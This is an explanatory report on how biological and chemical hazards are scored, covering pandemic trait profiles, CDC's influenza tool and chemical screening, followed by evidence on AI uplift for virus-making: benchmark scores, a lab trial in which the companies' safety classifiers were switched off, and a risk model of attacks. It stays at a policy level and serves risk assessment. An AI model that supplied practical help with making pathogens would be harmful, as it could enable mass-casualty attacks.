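If people with a disease feel well enough to meet 10 people a day for 6 days and infect 5% of them, the disease has an R0 of 3. If it kills 1% of the people it infects, it causes about 9,400 deaths in the town of one million. A more severe disease might be just as infectious per contact, but make its patients take to their beds after 2 days and meet only 2 people a day after that. Its R0 would be 2 × 10 × 0.05 + 4 × 2 × 0.05 = 1.4. If it killed 1.5% of the people it infected, it would cause about 7,700 deaths in the same town, so total harm would be almost a fifth lower even though harm per case would be 50% higher.

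An assessor who combined the R0 of the milder disease with the fatality rate of the more severe one would expect 14,100 deaths. This mistake is easy to make when a different expert scores each factor.

Jones and colleagues describe an inverse relationship between how deadly a virus is and how well it spreads as a known phenomenon. Their example is Ebola, which often kills patients before they can infect many others. Biologists dispute how general this trade-off is, and a simple model suggests that death alone has a fairly small effect. Let *b* be the number of people a patient infects per day, *g* the daily rate of recovery and *m* the daily rate of death. Then:

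R0 = b / (g + m)

The share of patients who die is m / (g + m), so the formula can also be written with the infection fatality ratio (IFR):

R0 = (b / g) × (1 − IFR)

Here b / g is what R0 would be if nobody died. Hazard A has an R0 of 3 and kills 10% of the people it infects, so without any deaths its R0 would be about 3.3. Even if a disease killed half its patients, their deaths would only halve its R0. The effect is smaller still if patients die after they have stopped being infectious. Bed rest, isolation and public alarm can reduce spread much more, but only if symptoms appear before most transmission happens.

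Untreated HIV is deadly but can still spread widely, because patients can infect others for years before they fall seriously ill. Smallpox was deadly and easy to notice, yet it killed 300 million people in the 20th century, by an estimate that Jones and colleagues cite. In some versions of the trade-off, severity and spread also rise together at first, because a pathogen that multiplies faster in the body may be both more harmful and more infectious. An assessor therefore can't apply the same correction to every disease.

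Jones and colleagues nevertheless build a trade-off into their scoring. A death rate between 1% and 5% gets the top score of 5, a rate between 5% and 10% gets a 4, and anything above 10% gets a 3. They say they chose this peak because all the modern pandemic viruses they assessed had death rates between 1% and 5%. But their own figures for the 2009 influenza pandemic, 151,000 to 575,000 deaths among 60 to 184 million infections, give a death rate between 0.08% and 0.96%, which is below that range.

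The scheme also counts silent transmission twice, once as a separate trait and again in the incubation period score. Adding or multiplying related traits gives their common cause extra weight, and the final number doesn't show this.

### Requiring every condition

Another way to combine factors is to require all of them. Under the chemical test that Persson and colleagues proposed, a substance threatens the whole planet only if it meets all three conditions: it has an unknown disruptive effect, the effect is discovered only when the problem is global, and the effect is irreversible.

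For graded scores, taking the lowest of the three is closer to "and" than multiplying them, because in a product a very high score on one factor can make up for a low score on another. Hazard D, with scores of 2, 2 and 2, then gets a 2, and hazard E, with 1, 3 and 3, gets a 1. Renaming the levels 1, 4 and 5 still leaves D above E. The rule requires that a 2 on one factor mean roughly the same degree of concern as a 2 on another.

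A rule that requires a hazard to meet every condition can exclude very harmful ones. A profile that required wide spread, high severity and low detectability would leave out hazard A because doctors recognise it quickly, even though it kills more people than B if nobody responds. The rule works for identifying one kind of threat, but a hazard that fails it isn't necessarily safe.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are the clearest example of a substance that passed the chemical test. Scheringer and colleagues say that CFCs meet all its conditions. They were stable enough in the lower atmosphere to reach the ozone layer. Molina and Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs were destroying ozone there, and other scientists later measured the ozone hole. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty to control the gases, came into force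 in 1989. Many CFCs last for decades, so the damage would continue after production stopped.

Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis in 1974, before anyone had measured the hole, so the timing fits the second condition only if the condition is worded broadly enough. *The Global Threat from the Irreversible Accumulation of Trifluoroacetic Acid (TFA)* quotes a version in which the effect remains undiscovered until global impacts have appeared or "inevitably will be" apparent. That version covers this case because people had already released large amounts of CFCs into the air by 1974.

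CFCs also show why it is hard to score an unknown effect. They are not very poisonous and mostly don't burn, so an assessor in 1970 could reasonably have given them the lowest severity score. Multiplying the three scores would then have kept their overall rating low. The stability that made CFCs convenient also made them dangerous, but nobody could have included damage to the ozone layer in a severity score before knowing it was possible.

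The computer screening of 8,648 industrial chemicals described earlier avoided this problem by leaving effects out. Its designers multiplied estimates of physical properties, which are real quantities and so, unlike ranks, can legitimately be multiplied. They chose multiplication to represent the word "and" in legal definitions such as "persistent and bioaccumulative" (long-lasting and prone to build up in living things).

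One extreme factor could still dominate the result. Eleven fluorinated chemicals scored above 90 out of 100 on all four profiles, mostly because computer models estimated very long lifetimes for them. Scores also depended strongly on the choice of profile. Of the 405 chemicals that scored above 90 on the profile for long-lasting pollutants that travel in water, 299 did not score above 90 on any other profile.

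The screen gave a high score to dichloromethane, a solvent that other researchers had recently identified as a threat to the ozone layer. It also gave decabromobiphenyl, which hardly evaporates, a surprisingly high score for travel through the air. The dichloromethane result is encouraging, but one success doesn't show how often high scores are justified.

The paper on TFA, a very persistent acid that forms when some replacements for CFCs break down, argues that this current pollutant meets the first condition partly because its concentrations could exceed safety limits without anyone knowing. But a safety limit exists because scientists already know or suspect an effect. The paper adds that TFA may have other, undiscovered effects, but that is true of almost any chemical. If that possibility were enough, almost every chemical would meet the condition.

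MacLeod and colleagues suggest dividing the work. Assessors can use exposure profiles to find chemicals that would be widespread and hard to remove if they turned out to be harmful. Other scientists would monitor and study vital Earth processes, so that they might notice a disruption whose cause no one yet suspects.

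## How well profiles of pathogens have predicted pandemics

Health agencies have mostly prepared for epidemics by working from lists of known pathogens. Vaccine developers need a list because they can't make a vaccine against a trait, but a list leaves out any pathogen that nobody has discovered yet.

In *The Characteristics of Pandemic Pathogens*, a 2018 study from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Adalja, Watson and colleagues proposed starting from pathogens' traits rather than from lists of pathogens. They credited lists with getting pandemic preparedness started, but warned that people come to treat them as complete. Being listed can also bring funding, so advocates for a neglected disease have a reason to get it listed even if it could never cause a pandemic. In a talk the same year, Adalja said that people had largely adopted the Soviet biological weapons programme's list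 and added a few things to it.

The World Health Organization has since moved partway from lists to profiles. In 2018 it introduced "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen that could cause a serious international epidemic, according to The Scientist's *Preparing for Disease X in a Changing World*. More than 200 scientists from over 50 countries contributed to WHO's *Pathogens prioritization* (2024), and The Standard's *Disease X* reports that they now assess whole families of pathogens.

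### The Johns Hopkins profile

Adalja and colleagues reviewed published research on every class of microbe and interviewed more than 120 experts from universities, industry and government. They discussed their preliminary findings with many of these experts at a meeting on 9 November 2017. They sought pathogens that could cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as a disaster beyond the combined ability of governments and companies to control. This definition is much stricter than that of a pandemic, and the mild influenza pandemic of 2009 would not meet it.

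These are the main traits they named:

| Trait | Factor | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient spread between people, especially by the respiratory route | Spread | Basic sanitation can stop cholera, but people can't stop breathing |
| Contagious before symptoms or during mild illness | Detectability | Infected people carry on with their daily lives |
| An appreciable death rate | Severity | The rate can be low if enough people catch the disease, as in 1918 |
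| Little immunity in the population | None of the three | More people can catch it |
| No effective or widely available vaccine or treatment | None of the three | Doctors have nothing ready to use |

The same virus can fit the profile at one time and not at another, because immunity and treatment depend on the population as well as the pathogen. Smallpox spread rapidly through the Americas after 1492 because nobody there had any immunity.

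Adalja and colleagues then considered which class of microbe was most likely to have these traits. Antibiotics work against a wide range of bacteria, most fungi grow poorly at human body temperature, and prions, the infectious proteins behind mad cow disease, need unusual conditions to spread, such as contaminated food. But viruses multiply and mutate quickly, and no drug works against a wide range of them. Viruses with genes made of RNA generally mutate faster than those with DNA. The group therefore concluded that the most probable natural cause of a global catastrophe is an RNA virus that spreads by the respiratory route.

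This was meant as a priority rather than a rule. Smallpox, one of the deadliest diseases in history, is caused by a DNA virus. Some participants also thought that human mistakes and poor preparation would matter more than any trait of a microbe. In 2014, for example, people at first mistook Ebola in West Africa for cholera, an error that a profile of the virus could not have included and that delayed the response by months.

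### Emergence and impact as separate scores

CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool* covers only influenza A viruses that circulate in animals but not in people. Experts use it to give each virus one score for how likely it is to become able to spread steadily from person to person, which CDC calls emergence, and another for how badly it would affect public health if it did, which CDC calls impact.

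The experts rate 10 elements from 1 to 10. The elements cover the virus, people's immunity to it, and the infections already seen in animals and people. Both scores use the same ratings but weight them differently. Human infections have the most weight in the emergence score, where disease severity ranks ninth. Severity has the most weight in the impact score. A score below 4 counts as low risk, 4 to 7.9 as moderate, and 8 or more as high.

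The weights made a difference in 2013, when a bird influenza called H7N9 began infecting people in China. Laboratory studies of how well it spread between animals were not yet finished, so CDC calculated the scores with three different ratings for that element. Ratings of 1, 7 and 10 gave emergence scores of 5.2, 6.4 and 7.0, and impact scores of 7.1, 7.4 and 7.5. The impact score changed less because the missing element made up only 3% of it, compared with 19% of the emergence score. Officials could therefore trust the impact score while the emergence score was still uncertain. A month later, with the results in, CDC scored the virus at 6.4 for emergence and 7.2 for impact. In every assessment, CDC also asks each expert for the lowest and highest rating they would accept from a colleague, and uses the answers to put a range around each score.

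Scoring emergence and impact separately shows differences between viruses that a single rating would obscure. By 2017, the CDC had assessed a swine influenza virus that scored about as high as H7N9 for emergence but much lower for impact. The two viruses would justify quite different spending on vaccines.

None of the ten elements measures silent transmission. This is a small problem for influenza, because people with influenza can generally infect others before they feel ill, but it would be a serious omission if anyone adapted the tool for other viruses.

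CDC uses the tool mainly to help decide which viruses to develop vaccines against and where more research would be useful. Officials don't base these decisions on the scores alone. After a 2014 comparison of H5N1 bird influenza viruses, US officials chose the third-ranked strain for the vaccine stockpile, partly because of production deadlines and existing contracts.

CDC (2024) rated an H5N1 virus from a patient in Texas as a moderate risk, with a score of 5.79 according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CDC raises bird flu risk assessment*. It gave two more H5N1 viruses the same rating in 2025. Yet CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026), published on 23 November, describes the current risk to the public as low. It reports 75 confirmed human infections with H5 viruses in the United States since 2024, with three deaths and no known spread between people.

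The two ratings are compatible because "moderate" describes what the virus could become and "low" describes the danger now. CDC assesses the present danger separately, in *Risk to People in the United States from Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza*, where it also considers the resources available to limit the harm. A news report that quotes only one rating can easily mislead readers.

### Wildfire and stealth pandemics

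*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes two extreme cases. Both spread fast and do great harm, but one is very easy to detect and the other very hard.

| | Wildfire pandemic | Stealth pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Very high | High |
| Severity | High, soon after infection | High, but only years later |
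| Detectability | High | Very low |
| How society could collapse | Too many essential workers die or refuse to work | Most people catch the disease before anyone knows it is dangerous |
| Main defences | Reliable protective equipment, for essential workers first | Early warning, trusted experts, new treatments, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air |

Hazard A, the visible disease that kills 10% of the people it infects, is a milder version of the wildfire case. With an R0 of 3, it dies out when isolation is 90% effective. If its R0 were 8, the same isolation would leave R at 1.52, equal to hazard B's, and about 59,000 people would die in the town of one million. So a disease that spreads very well can't be controlled just because it is easy to detect.

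In a wildfire pandemic, everyone already knows about the danger, so better tests would help less than better masks. Fear could add to the damage, because power station workers who think their job has become too dangerous may stay at home even when cases are falling. Gopal and colleagues propose giving essential workers protective equipment they can trust, and keeping everyone else at home until there is enough for the whole population.

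A stealth pandemic would cause no unusual deaths for years, whereas hazard B kills some of its victims soon enough for doctors to notice. Gopal and colleagues want laboratories to look for new pathogens by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, without waiting for patients to fall ill. Trusted experts also count as a defence, because after an early warning governments would have to persuade people to accept burdensome precautions while hospitals were empty and nearly everyone felt well.

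Vaccines might come too late even if the US government meets its goal of making them widely available 130 days after scientists sequence a new pandemic pathogen. The Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected about a quarter of North Americans and nearly half of Europeans within 100 days of its first sequencing.

No modern pandemic has fully matched either description. HIV has the long silent period but spreads much more slowly than COVID-19. The two descriptions are more useful for finding gaps in a country's defences than for forecasting. A country that prepared for only one kind of pandemic could still be helpless against the other.

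### The pandemics that came

Before 2009, pandemic planning centred on H5N1, which had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, mostly in Asia. The next pandemic virus was an H1N1 strain that doctors first recognised in a Californian child with a mild respiratory illness. Planners were right to expect influenza but wrong about the strain, the place and the severity.

By 2017, H7N9 ranked highest of the 14 animal influenza viruses that CDC had assessed. Nearly all the experts whom Adalja and colleagues consulted agreed that influenza A posed the greatest pandemic risk, with H7N9 a particular concern. In his 2018 talk, Adalja called H7N9 "probably one of the scariest viruses that we face." But a coronavirus caused the next pandemic, and CDC's assessment tool could not have ranked it because the tool covers only influenza.

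This should not count as a failed prediction. CDC states that its tool cannot predict the next pandemic and is not intended to. Even if H7N9 had been the most likely candidate, with a 20% chance of causing the next pandemic, there would have been an 80% chance that another virus caused it. A warning can also prompt action that prevents the event. China began vaccinating poultry against H7N9 in 2017, and human cases then fell sharply.

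The trait profile did better with COVID-19, a respiratory disease caused by an RNA virus that people can pass on before they feel ill. Almost nobody was immune when it appeared, and doctors had no vaccine or proven drug. Adalja and colleagues had also named coronaviruses as one of four groups of viruses, besides influenza, that deserved more attention. They pointed out that most countries tracked influenza far more closely than the others.

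The profile's success is real but less impressive than it looks. Any new virus that causes a pandemic will almost certainly meet little immunity and no ready vaccine, since otherwise it would struggle to spread, so those two parts of the profile could hardly have been wrong. The respiratory route and silent transmission could have been wrong, but someone who knew only that influenza had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 could also have predicted a respiratory RNA virus. The profile's main advantage over that simple forecast was that it drew attention to pathogens other than influenza.

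The profile also fits some harmless viruses fairly well. Those that cause the common cold have most of the traits, but not severity. But HIV, which has killed more than 40 million people, doesn't spread by the respiratory route, so an agency that watched only for close matches would have missed it.

A profile is also hard to complete early in an outbreak, when officials need it most. Jones and colleagues report that early estimates of R0 for COVID-19 ranged from 1.4 to 6.49. Perfect isolation would stop the disease only if the silent share of transmission were below 71% at the lowest estimate, or below 15% at the highest. Even officials who knew exactly how much transmission was silent could therefore have judged the virus fairly easy to control or almost impossible, depending on which estimate they used.

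### How much one pandemic can show

Gopal and colleagues estimate that natural pandemics killing at least a million people have historically occurred about once every 33 years. At that rate, evidence about how well any method predicts pandemics builds up very slowly.

Suppose that a good profile identifies the right class of pathogen 90% of the time and a poor one does so 50% of the time. Someone who starts out thinking a profile is equally likely to be good or poor should be 64% confident it is good after one correct prediction. Reaching 95% would take five correct predictions in a row, or about 165 years of pandemics. COVID-19 is the only pandemic on that scale to have begun since the Johns Hopkins study.

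Older pandemics can't provide the missing evidence, because Adalja and colleagues used them to choose the traits. A profile based on the 1918 pandemic will fit that pandemic. COVID-19 is also an imperfect test of a profile designed for global catastrophes, because societies kept functioning even though it killed perhaps 20 million people by the end of 2022.

Holmes, Vora and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Evidence to Guide Primary Prevention of Pathogen X*, consider getting more data from animal viruses that often infect people but don't spread between them. Every human case of such a virus comes directly from an animal, so researchers can study how viruses make that jump without having to separate out infections that people caught from each other. These viruses provide the most data, but they lack the ability to spread between people that a pandemic virus needs. Researchers therefore can't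 assume that the lessons apply to a virus that seldom jumps but then spreads well.

Even a good profile can support some predictions much better than others. The table assumes one pandemic every 33 years on average, a 90% chance that a respiratory RNA virus causes it, and 50 such viruses, all equally likely to be the cause. The 90% and the 50 are invented figures.

| Prediction | Chance of being right |
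|---|---|
| A respiratory RNA virus will cause the next pandemic | 90% |
| A pandemic will begin in the next ten years | 26% |
| One particular virus will cause the next pandemic | 1.8% |
| That virus will cause a pandemic next year | 0.05% |

A government that plans for the whole class can buy ventilation, protective equipment and laboratories that can identify an unfamiliar infection, all of which help against many viruses. A vaccine stockpile protects against a particular virus, and the government should expect that most of the viruses it stockpiles against will not cause a pandemic. A stockpile may still be worth buying, since a vaccine costs little compared with a pandemic.

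Adalja and colleagues also recommended developing antiviral drugs for respiratory RNA viruses. In 2018, highly effective drugs of this kind existed only for influenza.

### Adding the population and its defences

CDC's influenza tool includes immunity and antiviral drugs among its ten elements. A ranking for Eastern Africa gives much more attention to a population's defences. For that ranking, 28 experts at a workshop in Comoros in May 2023 scored 22 diseases from 1 to 4 on each of 19 criteria (Kamara, Guyassa and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritisation and risk ranking of epidemic-prone diseases for emergency preparedness and response*).

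Nine of the criteria concern the threat: whether the disease is likely to circulate or get worse, how well it could spread, and how much harm it would do. The other ten concern the response. One is the general level of preparedness, and the rest cover the availability, effectiveness and public acceptance of vaccines, drugs and other measures such as isolation and mosquito nets. An effective vaccine that most people refuse would score well on effectiveness but badly on acceptance.

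Kamara and colleagues multiplied the average score for epidemic potential by the average for severity to get a risk score. They reported preparedness separately, with a higher score meaning better prepared. These are five of the results:

| Disease | Epidemic potential | Severity | Risk | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola | 3.3 | 3.8 | 12.7 | 2.3 |
| COVID-19 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 9.9 | 2.9 |
| Measles | 3.3 | 2.6 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
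| Unknown disease | 2.6 | 2.8 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| Mpox | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 2.0 |

The unknown disease came joint eleventh for risk but had the lowest preparedness score. If planners divided each disease's risk score by its preparedness score, the unknown disease would rise to third. This is only an illustration, because the scores are ordinal. Combining them would also count some defences twice, since the experts were already supposed to consider available treatments when they scored the death rate.

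Reporting preparedness separately is more useful to a health ministry, which can't change how a virus spreads but can train staff and order vaccines. It also shows that two diseases with similar risk scores may need different amounts of work. Measles scored 8.6 for risk and 3.0 for preparedness, while Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever scored 8.2 and 2.0.

This exercise also has no separate criterion for silent transmission, and the ability to detect an outbreak is only one part of the general preparedness criterion. Ebola and COVID-19 have the same score for epidemic potential, although Ebola patients are usually too ill to move around when they are most contagious, and only COVID-19 has spread around the world. The equal scores may be reasonable for a region with repeated Ebola outbreaks, but they would be a poor guide to a global pandemic.

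Kamara and colleagues acknowledge that recent outbreaks of Ebola and COVID-19 may have influenced the experts, and that giving every criterion equal weight may have made the results less precise. They recommend repeating the exercise every two or three years.

Mpox provided a small test of the scores. It had ranked joint sixteenth of the 22 diseases for risk. In August 2024, 15 months after the workshop, WHO declared it an international emergency as a new strain spread from the Democratic Republic of the Congo into countries including Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda. The risk score was little help in predicting this, but the experts had scored preparedness for mpox lower than for any other disease except the unknown one.

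## What AI changes in the assessment of biological risk

Hazard B, the hypothetical disease that often spreads silently, would have the same three-factor profile whether ten people or ten million could make it, but the risk of deliberate release would be much higher if ten million could. AI can increase the number of people able to make a pathogen without changing the pathogen, so a profile of the pathogen won't show the increase.

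To see it, an assessor also has to rate the AI tool and the person using it:

| Object of the rating | Traits to rate | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | Spread, severity and detectability | Which pathogens are possible |
| AI tool | What it can do, how reliably, and who can get it | The tool itself, with each new version |
| User | Skill, money, patience and intent | Skill, and perhaps the willingness to try |

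The ratings of tool and user depend on each other because an AI system's uplift varies with who uses it. Uplift is how much the system improves a person's chance of completing a task compared with the tools they already had. A student might need an explanation that would teach a professional virologist nothing, but the same student might be unable to run a design program that would save the virologist months.

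Steph Guerra, a biologist at the research organisation RAND, divides the risks in a similar way. In a podcast from RAND (2026), she listed three risks: help for people who want biological weapons, help in getting round security controls, and new designs that don't exist in nature. Security controls, like a stock of vaccines, are a feature of the society under threat rather than of the pathogen.

### Chatbots and specialised biological models

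General chatbots mostly collect and explain existing knowledge. They probably mainly affect how many people could carry out a difficult biological task. Biological design tools, which are specialised models that work with genetic sequences and protein structures, might affect which biological agents anyone can make. AlphaFold, the best known, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins.

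These tools are hard to use without training. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the reporter, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a protein in AlphaFold's database but could make little of the results. Far fewer people have so far been able to misuse such a tool than to download it.

AI agents may close that gap by running the tools on a user's behalf. Lee, Worland and colleagues tested agents built on seven leading models in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026). Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. Most could operate two specialised tools, though not consistently, and they often failed because of mistakes in handling data. Giving them more biological detail didn't reliably help. The models whose weights are not public also often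 refused the tasks.

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have built a risk index for the specialised tools. Lee and colleagues report that it identified more than 1,100 tools released since 2019, many with sophisticated capabilities. According to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly, RAND also has a tool that scores AI-assisted changes to viruses separately for how severe the change would be and how much technical ability a person would need. Separate scores are sensible because better AI can lower the ability needed without changing the severity.

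In 2025, the US National Academies concluded that AI tools could design simple biological molecules but not a whole new virus. The RAND podcast reported that scientists have since shown that trained models can design entirely new viruses, though these infect bacteria and not people. The result weakens the 2025 conclusion, but causing a pandemic takes much more than a working virus. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites a 2016 assessment that found it impossible to predict a virus's R0 in people from studies in animals. An assessor could therefore fill in very little of a three-factor profile for a virus that existed only as a design.

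### What tests on a computer have found

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, including what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, gave this and seven other biology tests to 27 models. OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on the virology test's questions without images.

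SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, reported that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the full test in April 2026, higher than every expert who had taken it. The comparison is inexact because experts often answer only some of the questions.

These scores measure a model working alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured how much a model helps beginners by comparing novices who could only search the internet with novices who could also use AI. On the virology test, novices without AI scored 5.1% and those with it scored 27.7%. Across all the tests, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling the odds of a correct answer. Scale Labs, which ran the study with SecureBio and two universities, says that novices with AI beat trained experts on several tests.

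That is a large uplift, but the participants only had to produce answers on a computer, not carry out any of the work.

### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, tested whether beginners with AI could do the laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous answers, were switched off.

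Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, with a virus not known to cause disease, on five tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff trained them in safety and in using chatbots, but not in the laboratory methods. The judges didn't know which group each sample came from.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
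|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. The second row's difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the third row's meets it. Participants with AI also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner.

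So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. At the observed success rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. For the models of mid-2025, a modest benefit seems likely and a very large one unlikely.

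### Why test scores and laboratory results differ

A test question already contains the technical terms an expert would use, but a beginner has to work out what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong and know what to ask next. This mattered in the trial, where chat logs show that the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but chose the right ones about equally often.

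Text is also a poor way to learn manual skills. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

Test scores also count each question separately, whereas a laboratory project fails if any essential step fails. A model that answers 52% of questions correctly would get five in a row right only about 4% of the time, if the questions were equally hard and unrelated. The effect is weaker in a laboratory because participants could retry, but a score of 52% still overstates how useful the model would be there.

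Poor use of the chatbots could be part of the explanation. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to them. But participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Newer ones score higher on tests, and OpenAI, working with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, has reported that GPT-5 improved a laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments. That shows a model can contribute to laboratory work, but not that a beginner could have used its advice. *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, a test by Benchling, which sells laboratory software, found that the 2026 models Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 scored 59.2% and 47.1% at adapting procedures so that they work. Their answers tended to sound sensible but miss how experiments behave in practice.

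The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) is less cautious, stating that chatbots can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. This is compatible with the trial, since beginners can fail even with good guidance. It would be risky to assume that uplift is still as small as it was in 2025, and Hong and colleagues themselves warn against treating their result as a worst case. The result also does not cover experts, who are better at spotting a wrong answer.

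### Turning a test result into an estimate of risk

Even if a future trial found a much larger effect, a government would still need to know how many more attacks to expect. Luca Righetti of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, developed a method for estimating this. Righetti also co-authored the laboratory trial.

The method covers a single scenario, in which a person or a group of up to five people, acting without a state or terrorist organisation, releases a virus that causes an epidemic. An epidemic here means more than 10,000 deaths. The model multiplies six factors:

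expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

*A* is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money to try. *L* is the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and *O* is the share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles such as security checks. *R* is the share who would try in a given year. *E* is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and *D* is the number of deaths if it does.

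Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for three groups. The AI scenario assumes that a trial finds a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus about as complex as influenza. It also assumes AI helps them write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates satisfactory. Where AI changes a figure, the table gives the values before and after.

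| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people (*A*) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus (*L*) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could overcome practical obstacles (*O*) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a year, per million (*R*) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per year (product) | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

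The last row adds up to 0.008 attacks a year without AI and 0.057 with it. Righetti puts *E* at 20%, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from about 0.16% to 1.1%. The published figures, which come from simulations that vary every factor, are 0.15% and 1.05%.

Most of the increase comes from non-experts. Biology PhDs' share of the attacks falls from about three quarters without AI to about a fifth in the AI scenario, because a small rise in the success rate of 20 million graduates adds far more capable people than doubling the success rate of 150,000 PhDs.

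An average epidemic in the model kills 2.5 million people. Righetti reports that yearly deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 and values the increase at about $100 billion. If AI or another tool also helped find new viruses with pandemic potential, yearly deaths would rise to 52,000.

The published death tolls are medians, although the report calls them expected deaths. An expected value is an average, and a few simulations with very high tolls would pull the average far above the median. In the simulations without AI, most tolls were between 146 and 35,000 deaths a year. If they follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, the average would be around 9,000, compared with the published median of 2,000.

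### The weakest assumptions

The hardest factor to estimate is *R*, the share of people who would try. Righetti counted about two attackers in the past 30 years who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one, which gives a rate of 0.01 per million graduates a year. A comparison with attempts to kill US presidents gives 0.1. The estimate of 0.03 lies between these two rates, with a stated range of 0.003 to 0.3. Because the factors multiply, a tenfold error in *R* for every group would cause a tenfold error in the estimated deaths.

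The figure for *E* is also mostly judgement. Righetti multiplies a 40% chance that a known design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that an epidemic then takes off. The result is 16%, rounded up to 20%. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Righetti left out details that might help an attacker.

The AI scenario starts with the result of a trial that would test graduates, but Righetti also doubles the success rate of PhDs and multiplies that of other people by ten. The scenario further assumes that easier methods would double the share of non-experts who try. Without that last assumption, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. A large part of the increase therefore depends on how people might react to AI, which no laboratory trial measures.

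Righetti leaves *O* unchanged when AI helps with attack plans, on the assumption that another change roughly cancels out the effect of that help. People who can already make a virus without AI are probably unusually capable, so they should also be good at overcoming practical obstacles. If AI lets less capable people make one, the average chance of overcoming those obstacles falls. Cox found the same problem of correlated factors in threat × vulnerability × consequence, and Righetti deals with it by adjusting the estimates by judgement. Righetti's summary tables label *O* as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, although the calculation uses it as the share who would succeed.

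Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. Of those willing to spend one month, about 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. Because most beginners would quit within a few months, AI would have to speed them up a great deal to raise their overall success rate.

Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model. Their median estimates of the yearly chance of an epidemic were 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. They had read Righetti's reasoning first, which makes the agreement less impressive. Some of their ranges for individual factors didn't overlap.

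The method still helps show which facts would matter. In the Active Site trial, for example, the rough 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on completing the core tasks runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points, so even its upper end is below the 10 points in Righetti's scenario. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the trial was shorter, supplied a laboratory and materials, and didn't require participants to join the tasks into one continuous project.

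If AI instead made both non-expert groups 1.4 times as likely to succeed (the trial's pooled estimate) and changed nothing else, the chance of an epidemic would rise by only about a tenth, because most of the risk without AI comes from experts. If experts gained as much, the chance would rise by about 40%. Evidence on experts could therefore change the risk estimate more than another trial with students.

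### How worried people are

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries mainly that AI will close the gap between skill and motive. In an essay that Transformer quotes, he warned that AI gives malicious people of ordinary ability access to intelligence they lack, and that if many of them had an easy way to kill millions, one would eventually do it. His argument holds even if most people, including most terrorists, don't want an epidemic. The AI chiefs who signed the June 2026 letter on DNA screening had a similar concern about knowledge barriers.

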